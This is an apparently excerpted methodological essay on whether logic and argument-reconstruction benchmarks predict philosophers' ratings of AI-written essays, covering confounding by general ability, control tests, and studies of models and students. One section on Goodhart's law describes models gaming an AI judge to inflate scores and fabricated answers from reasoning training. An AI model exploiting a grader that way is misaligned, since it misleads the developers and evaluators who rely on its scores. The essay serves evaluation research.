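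A study with 24 models is too small for its own factor analysis. Researchers could instead estimate the factors from the benchmark scores of several hundred models, which doesn't require philosophers' ratings, and then estimate where the 24 models with rated essays stand on each factor. Maimon and colleagues show that this needn't take many tests. They estimated the skills of 20 held-out models from 12 tasks each and reconstructed the models' other scores quite accurately.

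Expert ratings might depend only on the general factor. If so, sub-skill scores would predict them, but so would scores on a coding or science benchmark, and a developer could use whichever test is cheapest to run.

The best result for the proposal to use sub-skill tests would be that ratings are related to a logic or argument factor even among models with the same general ability. This relationship would still need checking against the rubric, because a link with rigour would make more sense than an equally strong link with originality.

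The ratings might instead correlate with scores on tests of summarising and following instructions. If so, ratings of the restyled essays would help show whether philosophers were rewarding polish or clarity.

Finally, the ratings might be only weakly related to every factor. This could mean that philosophical writing is a separate ability or just that the ratings are noisy. The reliability of the ratings can distinguish the two. Suppose the factors account for 30% of the variance in the models' average ratings and the reliability of those averages is 0.81. Then 19% of the variance is noise, and the remaining 51% reflects real differences between models that no benchmark in the battery measures. This would be a strong reason not to use benchmarks in place of philosophers.

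These patterns will be hard to tell apart if the factors are closely related. In the six-test example, suppose that essay ratings depend on the logic factor alone, with a loading of 0.6. They would correlate at 0.48 with each logic test, but also at 0.36 with each reconstruction test, because the two factors correlate at 0.75. Researchers would need more than 200 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the ratings' correlations with the average logic score and the average reconstruction score. If the factors correlated at only 0.3, about 60 would be enough. Before asking philosophers to read any essays, researchers should therefore look for tests and a set of models for which logic and reconstruction scores are less strongly correlated.

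## Separating the sub-skills from general ability

Stronger models tend to do better on nearly every test, so a high correlation between logic scores and essay ratings would be weak evidence that logic in particular matters for good philosophical writing.

LMCA's results follow general ability closely. Newer and larger models usually did better, and the ranking resembled leaderboards that combine many other benchmarks. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues had thought that some newer models might be worse at judging arguments, because developers train models to please users and perhaps not to question widely accepted ideas. The match with general ability isn't perfect. In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues noted that Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash beat their companies' other models on many outside benchmarks but not on the Conceptual Reasoning Index. An essay study needs models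 like these, whose sub-skill scores don't match their general ability, because the two then predict different ratings.

### Chemistry as a control

The simplest check is to give the same models a chemistry test and correlate its scores with the essay ratings. If chemistry scores predict the ratings as well as logic scores do, there is no reason to think the logic test measures anything specific to philosophy.

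Comparing the logic test with a control test in chemistry is only fair if both are equally reliable. Suppose the abilities the two tests measure both correlate with the ratings at 0.70, but the logic test has a reliability of 0.90 and the chemistry test only 0.50. The observed correlations would be about 0.66 and 0.49, so logic would look like the better predictor just because the researchers measured it more precisely. The control test should also use the same answer format and produce a similar spread of scores across models. Several control subjects are better than one, since chemistry problems also take some reasoning, whereas a geography quiz mostly tests recall.

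A small study could detect only a large difference between logic's and chemistry's correlations with the expert ratings. Suppose that, across 24 independent models, logic scores correlate with the ratings at 0.75 and with chemistry scores at 0.85. Chemistry's correlation with the ratings would have to be below about 0.58 for the difference to be statistically significant.

### Partial correlation and incremental validity

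Researchers can also adjust for general ability directly. A *partial correlation* measures how closely two things are related after removing what a third thing predicts about each of them. With s for the sub-skill score, y for the essay rating and g for general ability, it is:

r(sy, given g) = [r(sy) − r(sg) × r(gy)] / √[(1 − r(sg)²)(1 − r(gy)²)]

Suppose the sub-skill score correlates with the ratings at 0.75, general ability correlates with them at 0.80, and the two correlate with each other at 0.90. When we control for general ability, the correlation between the sub-skill score and the ratings falls from 0.75 to a partial correlation of (0.75 − 0.90 × 0.80) / √(0.19 × 0.36) ≈ 0.11.

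Suppose a model's general ability is one standard deviation above average. We would expect its logic score to be 0.9 standard deviations above average. If the score is actually 1.3 above, the model is better at logic than its general ability predicts, but the extra 0.4 raises the forecast of its essay rating by only 0.06 standard deviations.

*Incremental validity* is how much the sub-skill score improves a prediction that already uses general ability. In the example, general ability alone accounts for 0.80² = 64% of the variance in ratings, and adding the sub-skill score raises this to 64.5%. A developer who already has a good measure of general ability would gain almost nothing by also running the logic test.

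The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the raw correlation. If the sub-skill score correlated with the ratings at 0.85 instead of 0.75, the partial correlation would be 0.50 instead of 0.11. At 0.70, it would be −0.08. With 24 independent models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.31 to 0.50. An 80% chance of detecting an effect that small would require about 600 models.

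The measure of general ability shouldn't include tests of logic or argument, because adjusting for it would remove some of the skill the researchers want to study. Even if the measure excludes those tests, a partial correlation near zero wouldn't show that philosophers don't need logic. Skill at logic may contribute to a model's general ability, which in turn improves its essays.

### When the measure of general ability is noisy

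Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) show in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* that this kind of adjustment often fails. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49, and adjusting for the recorded temperature correctly reduced this to −0.02. But when they adjusted instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, the partial correlation was still 0.33 and highly significant. The ratings were a poor measure of temperature, so adjusting for them removed only part of its effect. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths independently of heat.

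A benchmark average is a noisy measure of general ability in the same way. Suppose logic has no effect on essay ratings beyond general ability, and true general ability correlates at 0.90 with logic scores and 0.85 with ratings. If the benchmark average has a reliability of 0.80, the partial correlation between logic scores and ratings, controlling for that average, would be about 0.40 instead of zero.

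More data makes this problem worse. In this example, a study with 24 independent models would find a significant effect of logic almost half the time, and one with 60 models would find it almost 90% of the time. A larger sample doesn't make the measure of general ability more reliable, so it only makes the false effect easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni find that false positives are usually most common when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Below that range, any effect is hard to detect.

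Their remedy is *structural equation modelling*, which estimates the underlying ability from several measures and allows for the error in each. Like factor analysis, this takes benchmark scores from many more than 24 models. If they have only one measure, they can work out how reliable it would have to be for their conclusion to hold, an approach that a PLOS blog post on the paper also recommends. For the partial correlation of 0.11, the required reliability is:

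r(sg) × r(gy) / r(sy) = 0.90 × 0.80 / 0.75 = 0.96

Reliability here means the share of the measure's variance that reflects the general ability relevant to essays. If it is 0.96, noise accounts for the entire partial correlation of 0.11. If it is 0.90, the corrected partial correlation is −0.29. An average of science and coding benchmarks could give nearly identical results every time and still have a reliability below 0.96, for example by leaving out the ability to organise a long text.

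### Changing one skill at a time

To learn how improving a model's logic would affect its essays, researchers have to change that sub-skill and see whether blind essay ratings change too. Even a perfect adjustment for general ability can't show this effect.

Researchers could make three versions of each of several open models: one trained on argument reconstruction, one trained for equally long on chemistry, and one given no extra training. They would first check that the training had improved reconstruction, including on tests in a different format. All the versions would then write essays on the same questions, and philosophers would pick the better essay in each pair. Comparing versions of the same model removes most of the differences in general ability. If the reconstruction version's true win rate against the chemistry version is 60%, about 200 independent comparisons would give an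 80% chance of detecting the difference. In practice the study would need more, because comparisons that involve the same model or question aren't independent.

The size of the effect matters too. In the invented data near the beginning, each percentage point of sub-skill score was associated with 0.08 rating points. If that relation were causal, training that raised a model's average score by 10 percentage points should raise its ratings by about 0.8 points. A rise of only 0.1 would suggest that most of the correlation came from something else.

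Researchers could use prompting, which takes fewer resources than training. They could tell a model to list its premises and look for counterexamples before it writes, then compare the essays with those from an equally long prompt that has it plan in some other way. Better essays from the first prompt would show that the procedure helps, but not that the model had become better at logic.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment with AI training, in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstruct 3,175 arguments from sources such as debate handbooks and newspaper columns, though language models had written more than half of them. The reconstructions averaged about eight premises, about 41% of which were only implicit in the text. A program checked whether the conclusion followed from the premises, except where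 the original argument contained a formal fallacy. An AI judge checked that the premises were accurate and that none were missing or unnecessary. Claude revised any reconstruction that failed.

Models trained first to reproduce these reconstructions and then on seven critical-thinking tasks did better on those tasks than models trained only on the tasks. The gains were larger than with two older reconstruction datasets, which contain shorter and more artificial arguments. This suggests that learning reconstruction can help with other kinds of reasoning about arguments. But the study tested models on benchmark tasks rather than essays, and some of the gain may have come from imitating a stronger model. An essay study could test for imitation by training another version of the model on Claude's summaries of the same arguments.

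### Does extended reasoning help?

Developers have changed many models substantially by training them to reason at length before answering. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models, one in each pair with this extended reasoning and one without, using LMCA's ranking error, for which lower is better. Extended reasoning reduced the error in six pairs, increased it in three and made no difference in one. The error fell most for a small Mistral model, from 0.165 to 0.150, and rose most for Claude Sonnet 4, from 0.098 to 0.112. On average, it fell by only about 0.001.

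Each score had a margin of error of about 0.02, larger than any of these differences. The margins on the differences themselves may be smaller, because both models in a pair rated the same critiques, but a six-to-three split could easily be due to chance.

Cooper and colleagues had expected longer reasoning to help. Their best guess is that developers train it mainly on mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to verify, and that the benefit doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, this counts against the idea that verifiable skills transfer to philosophy. But the comparison is a limited test of that idea. The models without extended reasoning still wrote out an analysis before giving a rating, so the experiment tested only the value of additional reasoning. Some pairs, such as Mistral's, were separately released models that may have differed in other ways. The models also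 judged only short critiques, and extra reasoning might help more with writing an essay, where a model can use it to find and replace arguments that fail.

Newer results are somewhat more favourable. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) reports that reasoning before rating reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error by 23%, from 0.065 to 0.050, and Qwen 3.6-27B's by 8%, from 0.108 to 0.100. However, the comparison ratings came from models that gave a number without writing any analysis first, so Opus may have benefited from the kind of ordinary analysis that all the 2025 models were already doing. The evaluation was also small, and the post gives no margins of error for these figures.

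Reasoning may help more if developers train models to use it for judging. *J1* describes a method that rewards models for reasoning their way to correct judgements of other models' answers. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained this way outperformed OpenAI's o3. This result fits Cooper and colleagues' explanation, but it doesn't show that such training would help with philosophy.

Training on verifiable problems might make essays worse. The 2026 blog post *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* argues that it may narrow the range of ideas a model produces and teach it to guess confidently, since "I don't know" earns no more reward than a wrong answer. The post cites OpenAI's finding that o3 made up answers to 33% of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor o1. It also says the same training probably helps a model check its steps and keep a long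 argument coherent. The post proposes testing which effect is larger by having philosophers grade the work of base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same open model. Its author knew of no such test. If logic scores rose from version to version while essay ratings fell, the sub-skill tests would be poor predictors of how training affects essay quality.

### Argument mapping at Princeton

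The evidence about teaching a sub-skill to people is better. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar for first-year students at Princeton. The students diagrammed arguments from philosophy papers such as Judith Jarvis Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". A diagram has the conclusion at the top, with reasons and objections branching below it, and distinguishes premises that work only together from those that support the conclusion separately. Students also had to add unstated premises. The course aimed for at least ten hours of practice a week, and instructors gave detailed feedback.

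Between 2013 and 2017, 105 seminar students and 56 other first-year students took logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, at the start and end of a semester. At the end, the seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly on average, and the others about 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.04. The seminar students had started with slightly lower scores, and adjusting for this reduced the difference from 2.1 questions to 1.5.

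Cullen and colleagues also compared essays by 15 seminar students with 44 essays from a large introductory philosophy course. Both groups had the same readings and topics. One grader, who knew neither who had written the essays nor what the study was about, rated them on nine-point scales and gave them letter grades:

| Measure | Seminar average | Lecture course average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | 6.7 | 5.3 |
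| Accuracy in presenting arguments | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Understanding of the arguments | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| Grade point | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The difference in the combined ratings was 0.87 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.26 to 1.48. These are large gains, and the ratings were blind, but we can't be sure that argument mapping caused the improvement. The researchers couldn't assign students to the seminar at random. For the LSAT comparison, they recruited mainly students who had wanted a place in the seminar and not got one. The essay comparison used students from a different course, with no earlier essays to show whether the groups began at the same level. The seminar students also had small classes and a lot of individual help, so they might have improved as much without the diagrams, as Cullen and colleagues acknowledge. They don't report whether the students who gained most on the LSAT also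 wrote the best essays. Evidence that those students did would link the sub-skill more directly to the writing.

Other research on students suggests the same. *Improving First-Year Writing Using Argument Diagramming* (2015) found that diagrams improved argumentative writing in a college course, even after adjusting for several other factors. Westfall and Yarkoni's objection applies here if those factors were poorly measured. Ricco's review *Argumentative Reasoning* (2025) reports that skill and training in such reasoning are associated with more effective written communication.

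It's doubtful how far this applies to AI systems. A student who maps Thomson's argument also practises reading philosophy closely, but a model may just learn to produce the required format. In the *LogicSkills* experiment, training a small model on one logic task barely helped it with a closely related one.

### When developers train on the test

If a test predicts essay ratings well, developers have a reason to train on it, and that training can make it a worse predictor. This problem is often called Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

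A reconstruction score depends partly on skill and partly on whether a model divides up its claims in the way the AI judge scores highly. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, and matching the judge may be easier to learn than better reconstruction. Suppose a model's score rises from 60 to 80, with 5 points due to better reconstruction and 15 due to matching the judge. A forecast based on how scores related to expert ratings before training would treat all 20 points as improved skill.

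If every developer's models gained the same 15 points this way, the correlation with essay ratings wouldn't change, but every forecast would be too high. If some gained much more than others, the correlation would fall. For example, if the unearned points varied between models as much as real skill did and were unrelated to it, a correlation of 0.70 would fall to about 0.50.

LMCA is vulnerable to this too. Cooper and colleagues warn that a model could probably score well "in meaningless ways". In the 2025 version, the researchers' own long critiques were almost always strong and model-written critiques were disproportionately weak, so a model could learn to recognise the writing style instead of assessing the argument. According to Epoch AI, the dataset isn't public, which makes it harder to train on directly. But a developer could collect similar ratings, or train an essay-writing model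 to get high scores from an AI judge trained on such ratings. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes this use of its judge as a natural next step, and predicts that models will find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Checking the resulting essays with another AI judge may not help, because tricks that fool one judge can also fool others.

Researchers can detect some of these problems without asking philosophers to rate more essays. If a model does much better on the published items than on new ones of the same kind, it has probably memorised the items or their quirks. If it does well on new items in the same format but not in a different one, it has probably learned the format. But a model could pass both checks because it had become better at reconstruction and still write no better essays, which only new essay ratings would reveal.

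Researchers therefore have to repeat the forecasting study with each generation of models. One model rated below its forecast would be weak evidence that the relation between test scores and ratings had changed, because the margin of error on a single forecast was about 1.9 points in the earlier example with 24 models. For the average of nine new models from different families, the margin would be about 0.8 points, so if their ratings averaged a full point below the forecasts, the old relation would probably no longer hold.

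Such a shortfall wouldn't show that training on the tests was responsible, since the new models would differ from the old ones in many other ways. If developers kept a copy of each model from just before that training, philosophers could compare essays by the two versions. If the trained version scored higher on the sub-skill test but wrote no better essays, that would be clear evidence that the training had made the test less valid.

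Researchers should also repeat the validation whenever the tests change, because a revised Conceptual Reasoning Index might not predict essay ratings well even if the current one does. Cooper and colleagues plan to retire tests from the index once the best models reach the ceiling, add new ones and perhaps change the weights. They loosely estimate that LMCA, which makes up 60% of the index, will start to reach its ceiling in the second half of 2027.

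## What the nearest existing studies found

To answer this question fully, a study would need the same AI models' scores on logic, argument reconstruction and counterexample tests, and blind expert ratings of their essays. The nearest existing studies either have only one of these or use data that is easier to collect, such as short chat replies instead of essays or ratings from the public instead of philosophers.

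### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) has scores for many current models but no essays. It is a weighted average of LMCA (60%), the consistency test ACCoRD (20%) and the decision-theory test DTBench (20%), and random guessing scores 0. With LMCA's ceiling at about 85, and perfect scores of about 100 possible on the other two tests, Cooper and colleagues estimate the ceiling for the whole index at about:

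0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

As of 10 August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Even with perfect scores on ACCoRD and DTBench, it would have needed an LMCA score of 56 to reach that total, so its ratings of critiques must correlate with the experts' at about 0.56 or more.

Models have much less room to improve on DTBench, whose philosophical questions have an answer key, than on LMCA, which tests how well they judge open-ended arguments. Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, or about 97% after adjusting for guessing, while the best LMCA scores are still well below their ceiling. Cooper and colleagues cite a similar contrast in a 2026 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement than human experts, though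 anecdotes suggested they were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

DTBench and LMCA scores may still be correlated, since correlation depends on whether the same models do well on both tests, not on how high the scores are. DTBench can no longer separate the best models, but it may have predicted LMCA scores quite well when models still differed a lot at decision theory.

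The official weights may also not reflect how much each test affects the ranking of the leading models. If these models' scores had standard deviations of 3 points on LMCA, 10 on ACCoRD and 1 on DTBench, the weighted standard deviations would be 1.8, 2.0 and 0.2. Consistency (ACCoRD) would then affect the ranking slightly more than judging arguments (LMCA) would. Researchers should therefore correlate each part of the index with essay ratings separately.

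The CRI could look more predictive than it is because AI models have improved over time. CRI scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the ratings of AI answers in Meng and colleagues' philosophy study also rose every year. Any benchmark that improved over the same period would correlate with those ratings.

Comparing models from the same company would be more informative. Anthropic, Meta and Google each have a model that leads the company's others on many outside benchmarks but not on the CRI. Philosophers could compare that model's essays with those of the company's top CRI model. If they preferred the top CRI model in all three pairs, this would be some evidence for the index, though it would happen by chance one time in eight.

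When Fable 5 refused to answer a question, Cooper and colleagues used Opus 5's answer instead. That's reasonable for a leaderboard, but in a correlation study, part of Fable 5's score would come from a model that didn't write its essays.

### From judging arguments to writing them

LMCA tests whether a model recognises a good argument, not whether it can write one. The two abilities are presumably related. When Claude Opus 4 overrated the bad critique about Aunt Dahlia, it explained that the premise about her belief "smuggles in normative content". A model that finds this explanation convincing could easily make the same mistake in its own essay. A model that judges well could also write several drafts and keep the best. But a model can judge an objection without having to think of it, and the ProofGrid results showed that writing proofs and checking them are partly separate skills.

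Researchers could measure how test scores relate to expert ratings with the method mentioned earlier, in which a grader model is given three expert-rated critiques of a position before it rates a new critique. Cooper and colleagues designed the method to score critiques written by other models. The CRI doesn't yet include scores for these critiques, though they hope to add a measure of how well models argue.

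Researchers could correlate each model's average rating as a writer with its LMCA score as a judge. If 24 models each wrote one critique of each of 100 positions, people would need about 400 hours to rate the 2,400 critiques at ten minutes each. With a model as grader, this would be a pilot for the full test that takes little human time, using single objections instead of essays.

The result could be misleading if the grader makes the same mistakes as the models that wrote the critiques. For example, if both treat a report of someone's moral belief as a moral claim, the grader would reward critiques that rely on this error. The three expert-rated examples might correct the grader, but only if one of them contains the error. Training the grader may help more with bad critiques than with good ones, since the judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* improved mostly at recognising low-quality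 critiques. Experts should therefore rate a sample of critiques from every model.

The choice of scoring rule can also change which models look like good judges. For the 2025 version of LMCA, Cooper and colleagues scored 28 models by both ranking error and custom weighted loss. The correlation between the two measures, calculated from the published scores, is about 0.88 across all 28 models. It is only about 0.41 among the 13 models with the highest ranking errors, partly because those models' ranking errors are so similar.

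For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked critiques more accurately than the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a ranking error of 0.118 compared with 0.143. But its ratings were further from the expert's, with a loss of 0.375 compared with 0.318. It may have been too generous or too harsh overall, which wouldn't affect the order. A researcher who tried both measures might find by chance that one predicted essay ratings better, so they should choose the measure in advance.

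### Benchmark scores and the public's preferences

In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well scores on 160 benchmarks and subsets of benchmarks predicted human judgements of open-ended replies. On a scale from 1 to 7, 2,104 paid annotators rated their preference between each model's replies and those of GPT-3.5. The comparisons covered 11,291 single prompts and 2,081 longer conversations, and at least three people judged each comparison. The prompts included requests for facts, recipes, creative writing and rewording a rude sentence.

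Most of the benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. Logical deduction, a task that Kearns also studied, was among the best predictors, but so were multiple-choice questions about nutrition, human ageing and public relations. The nutrition questions serve as a control, like the chemistry test proposed earlier, so the correlation with logic is weak evidence that logic itself matters.

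The correlations are hard to interpret because they come from only four models. All were Llama 2 Chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of text. Any two measures that improve with model size would therefore correlate. An irrelevant benchmark could also rank the models exactly as the annotators did by chance. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, so the chance of this is one in 24, and among 160 irrelevant benchmarks we would expect six or seven to do it.

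Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed the whole table of correlations and found three underlying dimensions. They interpret the largest as a general ability and the others as subtler patterns, such as one related to safety. But a table of correlations across four models cannot have more than three dimensions, however many abilities there are. A correlation depends only on how far each model scores above or below the average, and these four differences must add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth.

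Schaeffer and colleagues then tested whether benchmarks could predict the annotators' scores for a model not used to fit the formula. They fitted a linear formula to three of the four models, used it to predict the fourth model's scores, and repeated this with each model left out in turn. The predictions were generally close, but the formula used about 150 benchmarks and tasks, so infinitely many sets of weights would have fitted the three models perfectly. They warn against reading too much into the results because the sample is small. A formula based only on the number of parameters might have done as well.

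Some benchmarks predicted preferences poorly, including ETHOS (recognising hate speech), COPA and SIQA (common sense), and most of SciBench (science problems). Preferences on prompts about safety, and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest replies, correlated negatively with most benchmarks. Preferences on open question answering were unrelated to most of them, which surprised Schaeffer and colleagues because some of the benchmarks test question answering.

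These exceptions may be due to chance, but they suggest that a test can resemble a task without predicting performance on it. Argument reconstruction resembles part of writing a philosophy essay, but that alone doesn't show that reconstruction scores will predict essay ratings. The exceptions are also a reason to report correlations separately for different kinds of essay question, since an average could combine positive and negative correlations.

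In their comparison with Chatbot Arena, which covered 13 models from more varied families, Maimon and colleagues found that voters' preferences were only weakly related to graduate-level reasoning. This seems to conflict with the strong result for logical deduction in Llama 2. One explanation is that reasoning and the qualities voters like improve together as a single developer makes its models larger, but don't always go together across developers. If so, a study of essays that used only one family of models would overstate how well the sub-skill tests predict experts' ratings.

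An essay study could usefully copy Schaeffer and colleagues' method of comparing every model with the same opponent, in their case GPT-3.5. With 24 models, this takes 24 pairings, whereas comparing every model with every other takes 276. In an essay study, the opponent could be a human essay on each question. It would have to be of middling quality, because if nearly every rater preferred the AI essay, the comparisons would provide little evidence about which model was best.

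### Moral reasoning when the facts are less tidy

Researchers have also split moral reasoning into sub-skills. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested five:

- identifying the morally relevant features of a situation
- weighing how important each one is
- giving reasons why they matter
- combining those reasons into an overall judgement
- recognising what further information would help

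In the first experiment, six AI models and members of the public answered questions about 12 short cases from published datasets. In one case, a doctor in a war has enough medicine to save either a young child or an elderly person. Another 590 members of the public compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of five skills. No model did significantly worse than the human participants on any skill, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

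Kilov and colleagues argue that cases like these make it much easier for the model to identify what matters morally. Almost every fact about the doctor and the patients is morally relevant, and the case ends with the question of which of them to save. Other published cases use words such as "steal" or "lie", which immediately indicate what is at stake. In real life, someone has to notice the important facts among many unimportant ones.

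The second experiment therefore used 12 new cases based on unpublished stories. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details. They also included answers from professional philosophers and recruited 586 new judges from the public. The table shows how often each model's answer would beat the public's at identifying the relevant features, calculated from the study's Bradley–Terry strengths. "No clear difference" means the model's strength wasn't significantly different from the public's.

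| Model | Published cases | New cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Claude did slightly better than the public on the published cases but clearly worse on the new ones. It probably also did worse than Llama on the new cases, although the published cases would have led one to expect it to do at least as well. Claude and Gemini were also significantly worse than the public at weighing the features. None of the models differed significantly from the public at giving reasons or drawing conclusions, so the weakness seems to be mainly in noticing what matters and how much.

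The irrelevant details may not be the whole explanation, because other things changed between the experiments. The published cases may have been in the models' training data. The judges were different people, mostly from the UK instead of North America. The human answers were also new, and Kilov and colleagues had picked the best of several for each case but used each model's first answer. If the human answers were better in the second experiment, every model would have looked worse. Each model also gave only one answer per case, so one bad answer could count against it in many comparisons. A cleaner experiment would test each new case with and without the irrelevant details.

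The six models are also old, so the results may not apply to current ones. The lesson for test design doesn't depend on the models' age. In the forward version of the reconstruction test by Kierans and colleagues, the model receives exactly the premises it needs and only has to state the conclusion. An essay writer has to work out which of many considerations are relevant to the question. If models differ mainly in how well they judge relevance, test items that supply only the needed premises could miss the differences that philosophers notice in their essays.

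Giving models the whole encyclopedia article instead of one paragraph hardly changed their scores on that test, which is some evidence against this worry. But the models may have been answering from memory, so unfamiliar arguments would make a better check. Researchers could add a few true statements that play no part in the argument, ask the model which premises the conclusion needs, and measure how much the additions lower its score. They could then test whether scores on these harder items predict essay ratings better than scores on the items without added statements.

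Surprisingly, the judges didn't rate the philosophers' answers significantly higher than the public's on any of the five skills. Philosophers may be no better at moral reasoning, or five short answers may have given them too little room to show their expertise. The judges, who were members of the public, may also be worse than philosophers at recognising good moral reasoning. If so, we can learn little about expert ratings from Schaeffer and colleagues' results, because their annotators were ordinary users too. Having philosophers judge the same pairs of answers would help to settle this.

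Kilov and colleagues point out that their experiments can't show how the five skills are related. They measured only relative performance, and each answer affected the next. For example, a model that missed an important feature couldn't then weigh it. Scores for the skills would therefore correlate even if noticing and weighing were separate abilities. To measure the two separately, researchers could give every model the same list of features to weigh.

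### Would results from people carry over to models?

The test would be much easier to run on people, because a university can recruit hundreds of students, far more than the number of independent AI models available. With 200 students, an observed correlation of 0.50 between sub-skill scores and essay ratings would have a 95% interval from about 0.39 to 0.60, compared with 0.12 to 0.75 for 24 independent models.

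The argument-mapping study at Princeton doesn't report a correlation between students' reasoning scores and their essay ratings. Essays were rated for 15 seminar students, so even a correlation of 0.50 would have had a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.81.

A larger study of students should also measure general reasoning, which can be done quickly. *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (2026), a study of how well people build software by instructing an AI system, gave participants 12 minutes to complete a test called the ICAR16. It has 16 multiple-choice questions on verbal reasoning, visual patterns, letter sequences and rotating objects. In earlier research, ICAR16 scores correlated at 0.81 with scores on a standard intelligence test. Researchers could use a measure like this to check whether a logic or reconstruction test predicts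 students' essay ratings any better than general reasoning does, though they would have to allow for the noise in such a short test.

The raw correlation among students could understate the correlation among AI models, because students can't write as many essays, which makes their ratings less reliable. Suppose students' logic scores correlate at 0.35 with the ratings of a single essay each, and the reliabilities are 0.80 for the test and 0.50 for the ratings. Corrected for unreliability, the correlation is 0.35 / √0.40 ≈ 0.55. Models' test scores and average ratings might have reliabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, so if the same relation held among models, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of about 0.50. Students at a selective university also differ less in reasoning ability than people in general, which would lower their correlation further.

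But two considerations suggest that the correlation would be weaker among language models than among students. First, people who read and write well have an advantage on both reasoning tests and essays, which probably accounts for part of the correlation among students. Leading models all write fluently, so differences in fluency would contribute much less to a correlation among them. Second, developers can train a model on a narrow skill far more than any student would practise it, possibly without improving its essays.

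However, philosophical writing might depend on logic and reconstruction for much the same reasons in people and models. A student or model that misreads an argument will probably criticise a claim its author never made. The strongest evidence of a similar dependence would be that training in reconstruction improved both students' and models' essays, and by about as much for the same gain in test score. It would then be more reasonable to use results from one group to make forecasts about the other.

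A simpler check is to have the people who write the human essays also take the sub-skill tests. Suppose students who score 60% on reconstruction write essays with an average rating of 6, while models with the same score average only 4. The score would then mean something different for the two groups, perhaps because the models had memorised some of the arguments. A forecast for models based on the students' results would be two points too high, even if the correlation were the same in both groups.
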